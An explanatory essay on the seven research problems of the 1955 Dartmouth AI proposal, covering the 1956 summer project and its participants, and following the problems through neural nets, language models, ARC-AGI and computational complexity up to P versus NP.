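# The seven research problems of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal

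## What did the proposal ask for, and what came of the summer?

The Dartmouth proposal is a 17-page typescript, dated 31 August 1955, in which four American researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The foundation was a philanthropy that paid for a good deal of basic science. The proposal lists seven problems for the group to work on, from the speed of computers to the nature of creative thought. The study took place in the summer of 1956, and many histories date the field of artificial intelligence (AI) from it.

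John McCarthy, who had the idea for the summer project, was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow in mathematics and neurology at Harvard and had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York, and had designed the IBM 701 computer with another engineer. Claude Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably.

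The project's name came out of McCarthy's disappointment with *Automata Studies*, a volume of papers he had been collecting with Shannon. Shannon wanted a modest title that did not hint at machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, and few dealt with making machines behave intelligently. In naming the summer study, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" (McCarthy, 1987, *The Dartmouth Conference*). He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found an earlier use. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based largely on participants' notes and letters, adds a more tactical motive. The new name kept the project separate from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from its founder Norbert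 Wiener, whom McCarthy wanted neither to follow nor to argue with.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, rested the study on one premise, the founding conjecture: people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, learning included, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They gave no argument for this. They then listed seven aspects of the problem:

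1. *Automatic computers.* The computers of 1955 perhaps lacked the speed and memory to simulate the brain's higher functions, but the authors saw the main obstacle in their own inability to write good enough programs.
2. *Using language.* How can people program a computer to use a language, if much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules?
3. *Neuron nets.* How should one arrange a set of idealized nerve cells so that they form concepts?
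4. *The size of a calculation.* How can one measure the efficiency of a calculation, so as to rule out the wasteful method of trying every possible answer in order?
5. *Self-improvement.* By what schemes could a machine make itself better at its tasks?
6. *Abstractions.* What kinds of abstraction are there, and how could a machine form them from sensory and other data?
7. *Randomness and creativity.* Does creative thinking differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of chance, guided by intuition?

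Researchers have taken two broad approaches to these problems. Symbolic programs apply explicit rules to symbols, as in logic. Given "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", such a program uses a rule that somebody wrote to derive "Socrates is mortal". In machine learning, examples or trials determine the program's behaviour, rather than hand-written rules. Minsky described a simple case in his part of the proposal, a machine that tries out responses and, given a criterion of success or failure, learns by trial and error to behave as its trainer wants. The second problem on the list leans towards symbolic methods and the third towards machine learning, though a program can also learn rules about symbols. The founding conjecture allows both approaches, since a programmer can precisely describe either a skill or a procedure by which a machine learns it.

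### What the authors expected

The Dartmouth proposal said that "a significant advance" was possible on one or more of the seven problems if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. This was ambitious for ten people and two months, but the proposal did not promise a thinking machine, or even a full solution to any one problem.

McCarthy and his colleagues were more guarded in the individual plans they attached. Shannon warned that he might not manage the full two months. He proposed to design simple model brains for simple model environments and work up gradually to the activities people usually associated with mechanized intelligence, such as proving theorems or playing chess. Rochester wanted a computer to show originality, either by copying whatever the brain does or by running a program written to solve a class of problems that call for originality. He thought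 either approach would probably succeed eventually, but he could not say "how many years or generations it would take". McCarthy planned to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress, as a speaker of English can. He hoped that people could use such a language to program a machine to learn to play games well.

Minsky came closest to giving a date. He planned a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting, and he hoped that by the summer of 1956 his model of it would be "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer". Even if he had met that goal, the program would still have been unwritten when the summer began. Judith Hertog (2026), writing in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, misattributes Minsky's sentence to McCarthy and takes it as a sign of how optimistic McCarthy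 was about a machine that could imitate the human mind.

By spring 1956 McCarthy had narrowed the aim. In late May he wrote to Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research, that the group would concentrate on a way of programming a calculator (then a term for a computer) to form concepts and generalizations, though this might change once everybody had gathered. Minsky had been more optimistic in March, when he bet his fellow organizers that the participants would start out with "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters".

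McCarthy hoped for more than he put on paper. McCarthy (2006), in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, admitted that the summer had disappointed his "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI". This is a memory from fifty years later, but Ray Solomonoff, a participant, had the same impression. In an interview also from 2006, quoted by Hertog, he thought McCarthy had expected the group to "get something really going" by the end. The historian Pamela McCorduck, however, told a conference some two decades after the event that nobody had really expected to get through the whole agenda in one summer. McCarthy could have hoped for a breakthrough without forecasting one, and the only joint written forecast from 1955 is of the significant advance.

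### The money and the people

The Dartmouth proposal asked for $13,500, although the items in its budget add up to only $13,000. The largest item was $7,200 for six academic salaries of $1,200 each. McCarthy and his colleagues expected Bell and IBM to keep paying their own staff. McCarthy recalled in 1987 that they had asked for $15,000, but the 1955 proposal is the more reliable source. The foundation granted $7,500, a little over half of the $13,500 requested.

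From his first meeting with McCarthy and Shannon in June 1955, Morison had doubted that money would be available for such a visionary project. In a letter that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he told McCarthy that people at the foundation generally felt that mathematical models of thought were a challenging field for the long run but still hard to grasp clearly. He wrote that this justified "a modest gamble", but that his colleagues were very hesitant to risk a substantial sum.

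It is unclear how much harm the smaller grant did, because McCarthy's explanations conflict. In 2006 he listed the halved budget among the reasons why the group never worked together as planned. In 1987 he doubted that the organizers had even spent all of the $7,500, and he blamed the timing, because the money came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. If money was left over, a shortage of it can't explain much. The main reason McCarthy gave in 2006, that the participants had their own research agendas and mostly stuck to them, is more convincing.

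McCarthy's letter of May 1956 named eleven people, six of them for the whole period, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Two of the six, Donald MacKay and John Holland, never came, and Rochester sent a student, Trenchard More, to take his place for three weeks. Solomonoff's notes list twenty people who attended at some point. According to the notes, the project lasted roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August, rather than the six weeks given in many accounts.

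The daily sessions drew from three to about eight people. More took attendance for two of the weeks. From 16 to 20 July the only participants were McCarthy, More, Ray Solomonoff and Tom Etter; Minsky is not listed, so "throughout" has to be taken loosely in his case. The next Tuesday seven people came, including the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Dartmouth did not formally sponsor the event and holds few documents about it, according to Rauner Library's *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), a post from its archive, so much of the account depends on two men's notes.

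On 7 August, with ten days to go, McCarthy asked the others about taking up chess as a group project, possibly on an IBM 704 computer. Ray Solomonoff wrote down their reactions. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own approach, geometry. Shannon found chess interesting but was not convinced it had much to do with the problem. Arthur Samuel, who was writing a checkers program at IBM, thought checkers would do as well. Rochester would go along if nobody had anything better, but the discussion did not lead to a group project.

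The group did not write a joint report, although McCarthy later sent round a mailing list that promised recipients a copy of one. Minsky had recommended inviting Ray Solomonoff partly because he kept such thorough notebooks that a report would need little extra writing. Participants circulated their own papers instead of a joint report. The closest thing to a shared record is More's 19-page *Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Report on the 5th and 6th Week* (1956), eleven pages of which cover his own work on deductive systems.

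### The results

The strongest work on show came from two men who stayed only a few days. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, presented the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in symbolic logic that they had developed with their colleague Cliff Shaw. One could in principle look for a proof by a systematic procedure that leaves nothing out. The Logic Theorist instead rearranges formulas towards a goal and picks its steps by heuristics, rules of thumb of the sort people use, which often shorten a search but don't guarantee that it succeeds. (The group at Dartmouth looked the word "heuristic" up in a dictionary one afternoon.)

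The Logic Theorist was tested on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to base mathematics on pure logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter, and for one theorem it found a more elegant proof than theirs, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

Little of this came from the summer. Newell and Simon had already described the program in a RAND report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, which History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* dates to 15 June 1956, a few days before the first participants reached Dartmouth. In that report they specified the system and left aside its implementation on a computer. They published data from a computer version in February 1957, in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*. McCarthy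 recalled in 1987 that the team had come to Dartmouth with results from a running program, but given those dates, he may have placed the results slightly too early.

Minsky's geometry idea is more plausibly a product of the summer. A program searching for a proof in plane geometry can generate an enormous number of intermediate statements to prove, most of them false. Minsky proposed that the program draw the figure first and try to prove only the statements that hold in the drawing. For example, if two sides of a triangle clearly differ in length in the drawing, the program doesn't try to prove them equal. He worked through the procedure by hand in about an hour. Rochester took the idea back to IBM and gave it to Herbert Gelernter, a new recruit with a recent physics doctorate, who had a working geometry prover by 1959.

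The programming language Lisp grew out of the same project. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their programs in their own language, IPL, which stored formulas as lists. When McCarthy heard about it at Dartmouth, he thought the lists were a great idea but disliked the language. He wanted to add list processing to Fortran, IBM's new language for scientific calculation, and got the chance as a consultant to Gelernter. Gelernter's team built the Fortran-based version and made *cons*, the operation that builds lists, a function, so that a programmer could use its result directly inside a larger expression. McCarthy considered this addition essential. He then worked out how to define functions recursively, or in terms of themselves. Fortran did not allow that, so in the autumn of 1958 he started on Lisp, which displaced IPL.

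The summer also produced smaller contributions. Alex Bernstein of IBM described a chess program he was writing, and in response McCarthy thought up alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip lines of play that cannot change its choice of move. Bernstein was not persuaded. Ray Solomonoff circulated a paper on an "inductive inference machine", which helped to turn Minsky away from neuron nets. McCarthy's aim, in his letter of May, was a program that forms generalizations. Of all this work, Solomonoff's paper came closest to that aim, and the theorem provers had little to do with it.

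### Did it succeed?

In August 1956, Ray Solomonoff noted that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He had got his own report copied, met some interesting people and learned "how poor most thought in this field is". He allowed that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on more and more interesting special problems. He was hardly neutral, since he wanted a very general learning system and most of the others were working on chess, logic or geometry. Trenchard More, who had attended many of the same sessions, wrote a positive summary and credited a long list of participants with influencing him.

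McCarthy's later judgements of the summer were more consistent than his memory for figures. In 1987 he wrote that it had a "meager direct scientific result", though perhaps no more meager than that of many conferences, and that its value lay in naming the subject. He said much the same in a July 2006 talk, recorded in notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. The meeting's symbolic role, he said, had to his surprise mattered more than its results. His main evidence is that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, they were met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". McCarthy chose the name himself, so his view should be discounted a little. But Newell and Simon, who had the best results, went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years.

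The participants left without a common method or a general theory of learning, but they shared the conviction that a computer could be made to do intelligent things, and several of them built careers on it. Whether they had made the "significant advance" described in the proposal depends on the date at which one judges. In August 1956 the only strong candidate was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had brought with them. By 1959 there were also the geometry prover and Lisp, both of which can be traced to conversations at Dartmouth.

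## How did machines come to use language and form concepts?

Three of the seven problems, on language, neuron nets and abstractions, concern how a machine can generalize, or handle new cases using what it learned from old ones. The proposal bases generalization on a new word and its rules in the first, an arrangement of nerve cells in the second, and an abstraction from sensory data in the third.

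### A new word and its rules

In item 2, McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of handling words by "rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture". On this view, to form a generalization is to admit a new word, along with rules by which sentences containing it imply other sentences and follow from them. For example, someone who already has the words "brother" and "sister" can add "sibling" with the rule that Kim is Ben's sibling if and only if Kim is his brother or sister. With a further rule that siblings share a parent, the new word supports conclusions about families nobody has described yet. This example is not from the proposal, which admitted that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out a case. "Sibling" is also an unusually easy word to define this way, and the rules for a word like "chair" are much harder to write down.

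McCarthy's own plan for the summer started from a complaint about trial and error. A machine that tries out movements and sees what its senses report won't get very far, he thought. It has to do its trial and error at a higher level, by making conjectures and testing them, and people use language for that. English had four properties that he missed in every formal language of the time:

- Arguments in it can be short, with some help from informal mathematics.
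- A speaker can set up any other language inside it and use that language where it fits.
- Speakers can refer to themselves and to their progress on a problem.
- If anyone ever formulated it completely, it would have rules of conjecture as well as rules of proof.

McCarthy planned an artificial language that would share these properties and give every short English argument a short counterpart. He did not produce the language at Dartmouth. He told Grace Solomonoff in an interview that his work on expressing common-sense knowledge in mathematical logic did not really begin until 1958.

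Minsky had the same complaint about trial and error but proposed a different remedy. His machine would form "sensory abstractions", which group things it senses, and "motor abstractions", which group its actions by the change they make in the surroundings. One sensory abstraction might cover a closed door seen from any angle, and one motor abstraction might cover every way of pushing it open. By pairing the two, the machine could predict that it would sense an open doorway after pushing. Enough such pairings would make up the internal model Minsky planned, and a machine that used one would look rather "imaginative" from outside. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero (2019) works much like this. It learns to predict the consequences of its moves in an abstract code rather than in pictures of the board, and it searches through those predictions before it plays. But in 1955 Minsky had only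 what he called a very tentative proposal for how a machine would find its abstractions.

### Arranging nerve cells

The idealized nerve cells of item 3 go back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. Many people date neural network research from that paper, although other researchers were already working on the mathematics of nerve activity, according to *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Each unit either fires or doesn't. An active input counts as 1 and a silent one as 0. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, which is positive if the input stimulates the unit and negative if it inhibits it. It then adds up the results and fires if the sum reaches its threshold.

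Consider the concept "one or the other but not both", for a lamp that is lit when exactly one of two switches is up. A single unit cannot represent it. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must stay silent when both switches are down, so *t* is greater than 0. It must fire for either switch alone, so *a* and *b* are each at least *t*. Then *a* + *b* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, and the unit also fires when both switches are up. Three units are enough:

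| Unit | Inputs and weights | Threshold | Fires when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | switch 1: +1; switch 2: +1 | 1 | at least one switch is up |
| B | switch 1: +1; switch 2: +1 | 2 | both switches are up |
| C | unit A: +1; unit B: −1 | 1 | A fires and B does not |

With one switch up, only A fires, so C receives 1 and fires too. With both up, A and B cancel out, so C receives 0.

A and B stand for the simpler concepts "at least one" and "both", and C builds the new concept from them. A person who already had the concept picked the weights in this example. The harder part of item 3 is to get a net to find the weights itself. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician Good (1959) described this as the aim of Frank Rosenblatt, who designed a family of learning nets called perceptrons. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could tell classes of stimuli apart even if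 its builders did not understand the classes beforehand.

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb had offered a theory of how the brain forms concepts. He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. Cells that often fire together would then form a "cell assembly", a group that keeps itself active for a while and can activate as a whole when only some of its members fire. Such a group could serve as a concept, because a partial view of a triangle would still activate the triangle assembly.

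Hebb's cells could only excite one another, and his McGill colleague Peter Milner saw that this could not work. In *The Cell Assembly*, Milner (1957) compared the net to a nuclear reactor. In both, activity stays level only if each firing cell or reaction sets off one other on average. In a reactor, a small rise in activity lowers that average, and the reaction settles down. In Hebb's net, a small rise increases it, because cells fire more easily when many impulses arrive at once. The net therefore has only two stable states, "full on" and "full off", and cannot use either to distinguish a triangle from anything else. Milner added cells that inhibit their neighbours. If each cell could fire ten others, activity would spread, but inhibition would spread with it until only one impulse in ten got through. Each firing cell would then set off one other on average.

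Hebb had stressed inhibition in his master's thesis, according to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, so it is strange that he left it out of his theory. Milner's explanation was that many physiologists of the 1940s did not believe in it.

At IBM, Rochester and the young John Holland implemented the theory on a computer. In 2006 Holland told Phil Husbands, in *An Interview with John Holland*, that they became interested after a lecture at IBM by J. C. R. Licklider and visited Hebb in Montreal at least six or seven times. Holland ran his nets at night on the prototype of the IBM 701, while Arthur Samuel ran his checkers program. Rochester persuaded the laboratory's director that such unusual programs tested the machine well.

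Rochester and Holland made two separate models and published them in one paper with Lois Haibt and William Duda, *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (1956). Later accounts of the outcome disagree. According to *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026), a net of 69 simulated neurons failed to form assemblies with sustained activity. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) reports that Rochester was discouraged because the strengthening connections could let activity overwhelm the whole net. But according to the 1956 abstract, assemblies formed from an unorganized net on the IBM 704, then grew and split, and the net had a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. However, the assemblies did "not yet act just as the theory requires".

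The first model probably failed and the second partly succeeded. Rochester wrote in the Dartmouth proposal that a first set of experiments had forced a revision of the theory and that a second was under way. The abstract names Milner's theory as well as Hebb's, and *Nathaniel Rochester III (1919-2001)* (Modha, 2006) reports that the simulations ran on both the 701 and the 704. If so, the test counted against Hebb's original theory and gave some support to the revised one. More recent simulations with inhibition and more biological detail have produced stable assemblies. The result was still a setback for Rochester, who wanted machines that solve problems. He wrote that there were too many unknown links between what neurons do and how anyone solves a problem.

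### Minsky's turn to symbols

The paper that drew Minsky away from neural nets, the subject of his doctoral thesis, was Ray Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956). It described a device that learns from correctly worked examples and then fills in missing symbols. An example might have an equals sign and 1001 in one row, and 1001 again beneath it. After a different sign, the lower row has every 0 and 1 swapped. To make predictions, the machine collects small patterns of neighbouring symbols, called n-grams. One useful pattern is that wherever an equals sign stands to the left of a 1, another 1 belongs beneath that 1. Another pattern continues the copying along the row: if a 1 stands above a 1, and the upper 1 has a 0 to its right, then a 0 belongs beneath that 0. The machine keeps the patterns that predict well, joins them into larger ones, tests those and repeats the process.

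Solomonoff thought that people form concepts in the same way. He used "word" to mean any set of things or events, such as "cloudy weather", and a word was worth keeping if it helped to predict others, such as "rainy weather". This differs from item 2, where rules of implication give a word its meaning. He expected a fuller version of the machine to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English. The version in the paper could learn only the most elementary arithmetic, and he described it in almost enough detail to program. When he presented it on 10 July, Shannon told him to simulate it by hand, and McCarthy worried about how long some searches would take.

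The evidence for the paper's effect on Minsky is his own testimony. In a tribute after Solomonoff's death, he wrote that none of his theories of learning nets had seemed likely to lead to "high-level kinds of idea", and that Solomonoff's scheme "completely replaced" them. Tributes tend to be generous, but Minsky repeated the point in a 2011 discussion. He said that nets merely computed correlations, while Solomonoff's machine evaluated what different arrangements of symbols could mean. Minsky adopted the symbolic approach but found the work on prediction much less useful. In 2011 he was still not sure that Solomonoff's later theory of induction was "a good line to pursue".

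Neural nets and symbolic methods were about equally represented in the papers published after the summer. McCarthy had hoped to get several of the group's papers into a symposium on information theory that September but missed a deadline, so the proceedings carried only the Logic Theorist and the cell assembly paper. Within about a year, Holland noticed attention shifting away from learning. Adaptation "simply got shoved off to one side", he told Husbands, and the work on learning was cited but no longer had much to do with where the field was going. He attributed this to the eloquence of McCarthy and Minsky, the influence of Newell and Simon, and a general fashion for symbolic logic, though he admitted that the reason still wasn't entirely clear to him. Perhaps learning had lacked a forceful advocate.

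Training nets was also technically difficult. In a net of all-or-nothing units, a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show which weights to adjust. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a net with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some simple functions. The standard example is "one or the other but not both". Researchers solved the training problem by replacing the sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change has some small effect, and then working backwards from the error at the output to calculate each weight's share of it, a method called backpropagation. Several researchers derived it in the early 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa had it running on a computer by 1970, but it became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.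 In 2012, with the help of much faster hardware, a net trained this way on over a million labelled photographs won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field went back to nets.

### Learning a word by predicting it

A language model is a net of this kind, and its basic training resembles Solomonoff's exercise of filling in the missing symbol. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She took the bread out of the oven". A program first splits the text into pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and gives each piece a list of numbers, which are random at first. The net takes in the pieces before "oven" and passes their numbers through many layers. Each layer updates the numbers for each piece using those of the pieces before it, so the numbers for the last "the" come to include information about bread and about taking something out. The net then gives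 every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

If "oven" gets 1%, the error is large: 4.6 by the usual measure, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Backpropagation calculates how each weight, and each number in the lists, would have to change to make "oven" a little more likely, and the training program makes all the changes at once. It then repeats this for other texts, over trillions of pieces. Once the net gives "oven" 60% in a sentence like this one, the error falls to 0.5.

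The net learns about ovens without being told what an oven is, because sentences in which people preheat ovens, burn themselves on them and take things out of them all adjust the same list of numbers. The word "kiln" appears in some of the same contexts, so its list becomes partly similar. This lets the net generalize, applying much of what it has learned about ovens to kilns, which appear less often in its training text. A second round of training, on good answers and on people's ratings of answers, turns the predictor into a system that responds to requests.

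Under item 2, somebody would have to notice that "oven" was a useful word and write down what follows from it. In a language model, the step from "Kim is Ben's sister" to "Kim is Ben's sibling" is only a very likely continuation. This lets the model learn concepts like "chair", which has no tidy rules, and limits the damage from one bad example. Solomonoff had worried at Dartmouth that a machine without probabilities could "be seriously disturbed forever by one ill-conceived example". The drawbacks are that nobody can look up the rule behind an answer, and that a likely sentence can be false.

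Researchers were still arguing about this in July 2006, when Dartmouth held a conference for the project's fiftieth anniversary. Ronald Brachman, who specialized in representing knowledge with logic, quoted item 2's sentence about manipulating words by rules and argued that it had been a common basis for much of AI since. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, took the opposing view, saying, "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." Peter Norvig of Google gave the example of machine translation, where statistical methods could by then translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy even though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

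Brachman was right about the history, but Charniak's side has since won, and by more than he claimed. In 2006 statistical programs mostly did one job each, such as translating or parsing. Now a single language model translates, summarizes, answers questions and writes programs, and its makers did not write the grammar it uses. Item 2's other guess, that much of thinking consists of handling words, has held up better. Current models work through hard problems in long stretches of ordinary language, in which they propose conjectures, test them and comment on their own progress. McCarthy wanted an artificial language for this because no program of his day could use English, but now that programs can, English is enough. Formal languages are still used for checking, for instance when a program verifies each step of a proof that a model has written.

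### Concepts inside a trained net

The aim of item 3 was neurons that form concepts, and trained nets evidently have something like concepts. It is less clear where in the net a concept is. Good saw two possibilities in 1959. One was "one concept, one neuron". The other, from Hebb, was that a concept is the activity of a large group of neurons, with each neuron belonging to many groups.

Good thought the second far more economical, and explained why with a filing system of the time. Suppose each card has places for 100 holes, and each index term has its own random set of 9 places. To file a document under seven terms, a clerk punches all seven sets into one card, which fills about half the places. To find documents on a term, the clerk pulls every card with holes in all 9 of that term's places. A few wrong cards come out by chance, but there are nearly two trillion ways to choose 9 places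 out of 100, so the system can hold far more terms than a card has places.

Many researchers who study the insides of language models believe that nets do something similar. On that view, a net represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons confusing to examine one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They then trained a second net to find recurring patterns of activity across a layer of 512 neurons. It found more than 4,000, and in a blind comparison the patterns were much easier to interpret than single neurons.

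Researchers still disagree about how common such mixed neurons are. But even a neuron with a single function can be one of hundreds that together make up a concept. Similarly, unit A in the lamp example has a clear function but doesn't represent "one or the other but not both" on its own.

### Abstraction from a few examples

Item 6 asked for a classification of abstractions and for machine methods of forming them. Researchers have mostly skipped the classification and worked on methods and tests. A well-known test is ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, then at Google, introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). One of the public puzzles shows several three-by-three grids, each paired with a nine-by-nine grid. The large grid consists of nine blocks, laid out like the nine squares of the small one. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the matching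 block contains a copy of the entire small grid, and the other blocks are empty. The solver gets a new small grid and has to draw the large one, using the same pattern both as the picture to copy and as the plan for where the copies go.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles from this first version, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder second version in March 2025, and the o3 that OpenAI released that spring scored about 3% on it. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on the second version. The third version replaces the worked examples with small games without instructions. A player has to act to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning, which is close to the task Minsky set his machine in 1955.

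The argument for calling this abstraction is that the scored puzzles are new to the solver, which has to infer a rule from a handful of examples and apply it to another grid. It can hardly fill in 81 squares correctly by luck. But o3 had been trained on public puzzles of the same type, and its drop to 3% suggests that part of its skill was specific to the first version. A correct grid can also come from the wrong rule. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, had models state their rules on a simpler set of such puzzles and found that some correct answers relied on surface features of the grids rather than the intended idea. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of human-like understanding, but a weaker objection to the claim that machines now form abstractions from data, since a rule based on surface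 features is also an abstraction, though often a worse one.

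## How much work does a problem take, and does guided chance reduce it?

Two more of the seven problems, the size of a calculation and randomness, both start from the slowness of blind search. In item 4, McCarthy and colleagues wanted a measure of how much work a problem takes. In item 7, they offered a "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete conjecture" that creative people solve problems with less work because they have hunches, in which intuition guides chance.

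Item 4 deals with well-defined problems, where a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. Exhaustive search, which tries every possible answer in order, solves any such problem that has an answer, but the time it takes grows very fast with the size of the problem. Suppose a couple has to decide whether to invite each of 50 people to a wedding, and has a list of conditions such as "if Ann comes, then Bob comes or Carl stays away". There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible guest lists, and a computer that tests a billion of them a second needs 13 days. With 100 people there are about 10³⁰ lists, and the same computer needs 40 trillion years. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more people in the same time.

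Ross Ashby described the same kind of growth at the summer project on 23 July 1956. His homeostat was an electromechanical machine of four units, each with a magnetic needle that stayed in the centre while the system was stable. When a needle swung out and hit a stop, the machine changed some of its connections and tried again. According to Trenchard More's notes, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, the solving time rose exponentially with the number of units. To see why, suppose each unit has an even chance of being stable after a change, and all of them must be stable at once. Four units then need 16 attempts on average, and 40 units need about a trillion.

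According to Ray Solomonoff's notes of the talk, Ashby was fascinated that a table of random numbers "can give one all one wants", which left selection as the only problem. McCarthy also thought the only real problem was speeding up the search, and he had more ideas than Ashby about how to do it.

### Early results by Shannon and McCarthy

The Dartmouth proposal argues that ruling out exhaustive search requires a criterion of efficiency. That criterion requires a measure of how complex a calculating device is, which in turn requires a theory of how complex functions are. The proposal mentions partial results by Shannon and McCarthy but does not describe the results.

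Shannon's partial result on the complexity of functions was almost certainly a proof from his 1949 paper *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits*. It concerns functions that take *n* yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. There are 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, and a function can answer each of them either way, so the number of functions is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For five inputs, that is about 4.3 billion. There are far fewer ways to wire up a small number of switches, so small circuits can't compute most of these functions. Shannon showed that for large *n*, almost every function needs roughly 2ⁿ/*n* switches or more. For 30 inputs, that formula gives about 36 million. But the proof doesn't identify any of these hard functions, and proving that a particular function is hard has turned out to be much more difficult.

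McCarthy's result concerned Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory. In a talk at Dartmouth he argued that every mathematical problem can take the same form: given a machine *M* and a desired output *s*, find an input *p* for which *M* produces *s*. If *M* multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and *s* is 8,633, the answer is 89 and 97. Running *M* forwards takes one multiplication, while running it backwards takes a search. This makes the test in item 4 precise, because a machine can check any proposed *p* by running *M* on it. (A question that Ray Solomonoff asked McCarthy about the talk also helped him towards his theory of induction.)

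### From item 4 to P versus NP

Researchers settled on a measure of work in the 1960s. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns counted the steps a Turing machine takes as its input gets longer, and gave computational complexity its name. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed calling a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. This was the criterion that item 4 called for. Exhaustive search over *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ tests, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*.

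P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve efficiently. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check efficiently. "Is there an acceptable guest list?" belongs to NP, because the list itself is the proof. The P versus NP problem, which goes back to a 1971 paper by Stephen Cook, is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, a machine can efficiently solve any problem whose answers are short and quick to check, without exhaustive search.

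Item 4's definition of a well-defined problem comes very close to NP, sixteen years before Cook, but it doesn't require the answer to be short or the test to be quick. Without those requirements, "find the step at which this program stops" is a well-defined problem, since a machine can test any proposed number by running the program for that many steps. Yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether such a step exists.

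The logician Kurt Gödel got closer to the modern question in March 1956, three months before the summer project. He asked John von Neumann in a letter how fast the work of finding a proof grows with the proof's length, *n*. If the work grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. The letter became widely known only in the 1980s.

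The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a modern example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. But with three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so an efficient method for any of them would give efficient methods for all.

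### The position in late 2026

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow published that post on 3 December 2026, but AI had already settled several related questions. One concerned the wedding problem with at most three people in each condition, which is the same as 3-SAT, the standard hard problem in NP. Many researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-generated proofs that the hypothesis is false.

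According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), slightly more slowly than *n*. If the formula's unstated constant is 1 and its logarithms are base 2, the method beats exhaustive search only above 65,536 guests. It also gives no new result for some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

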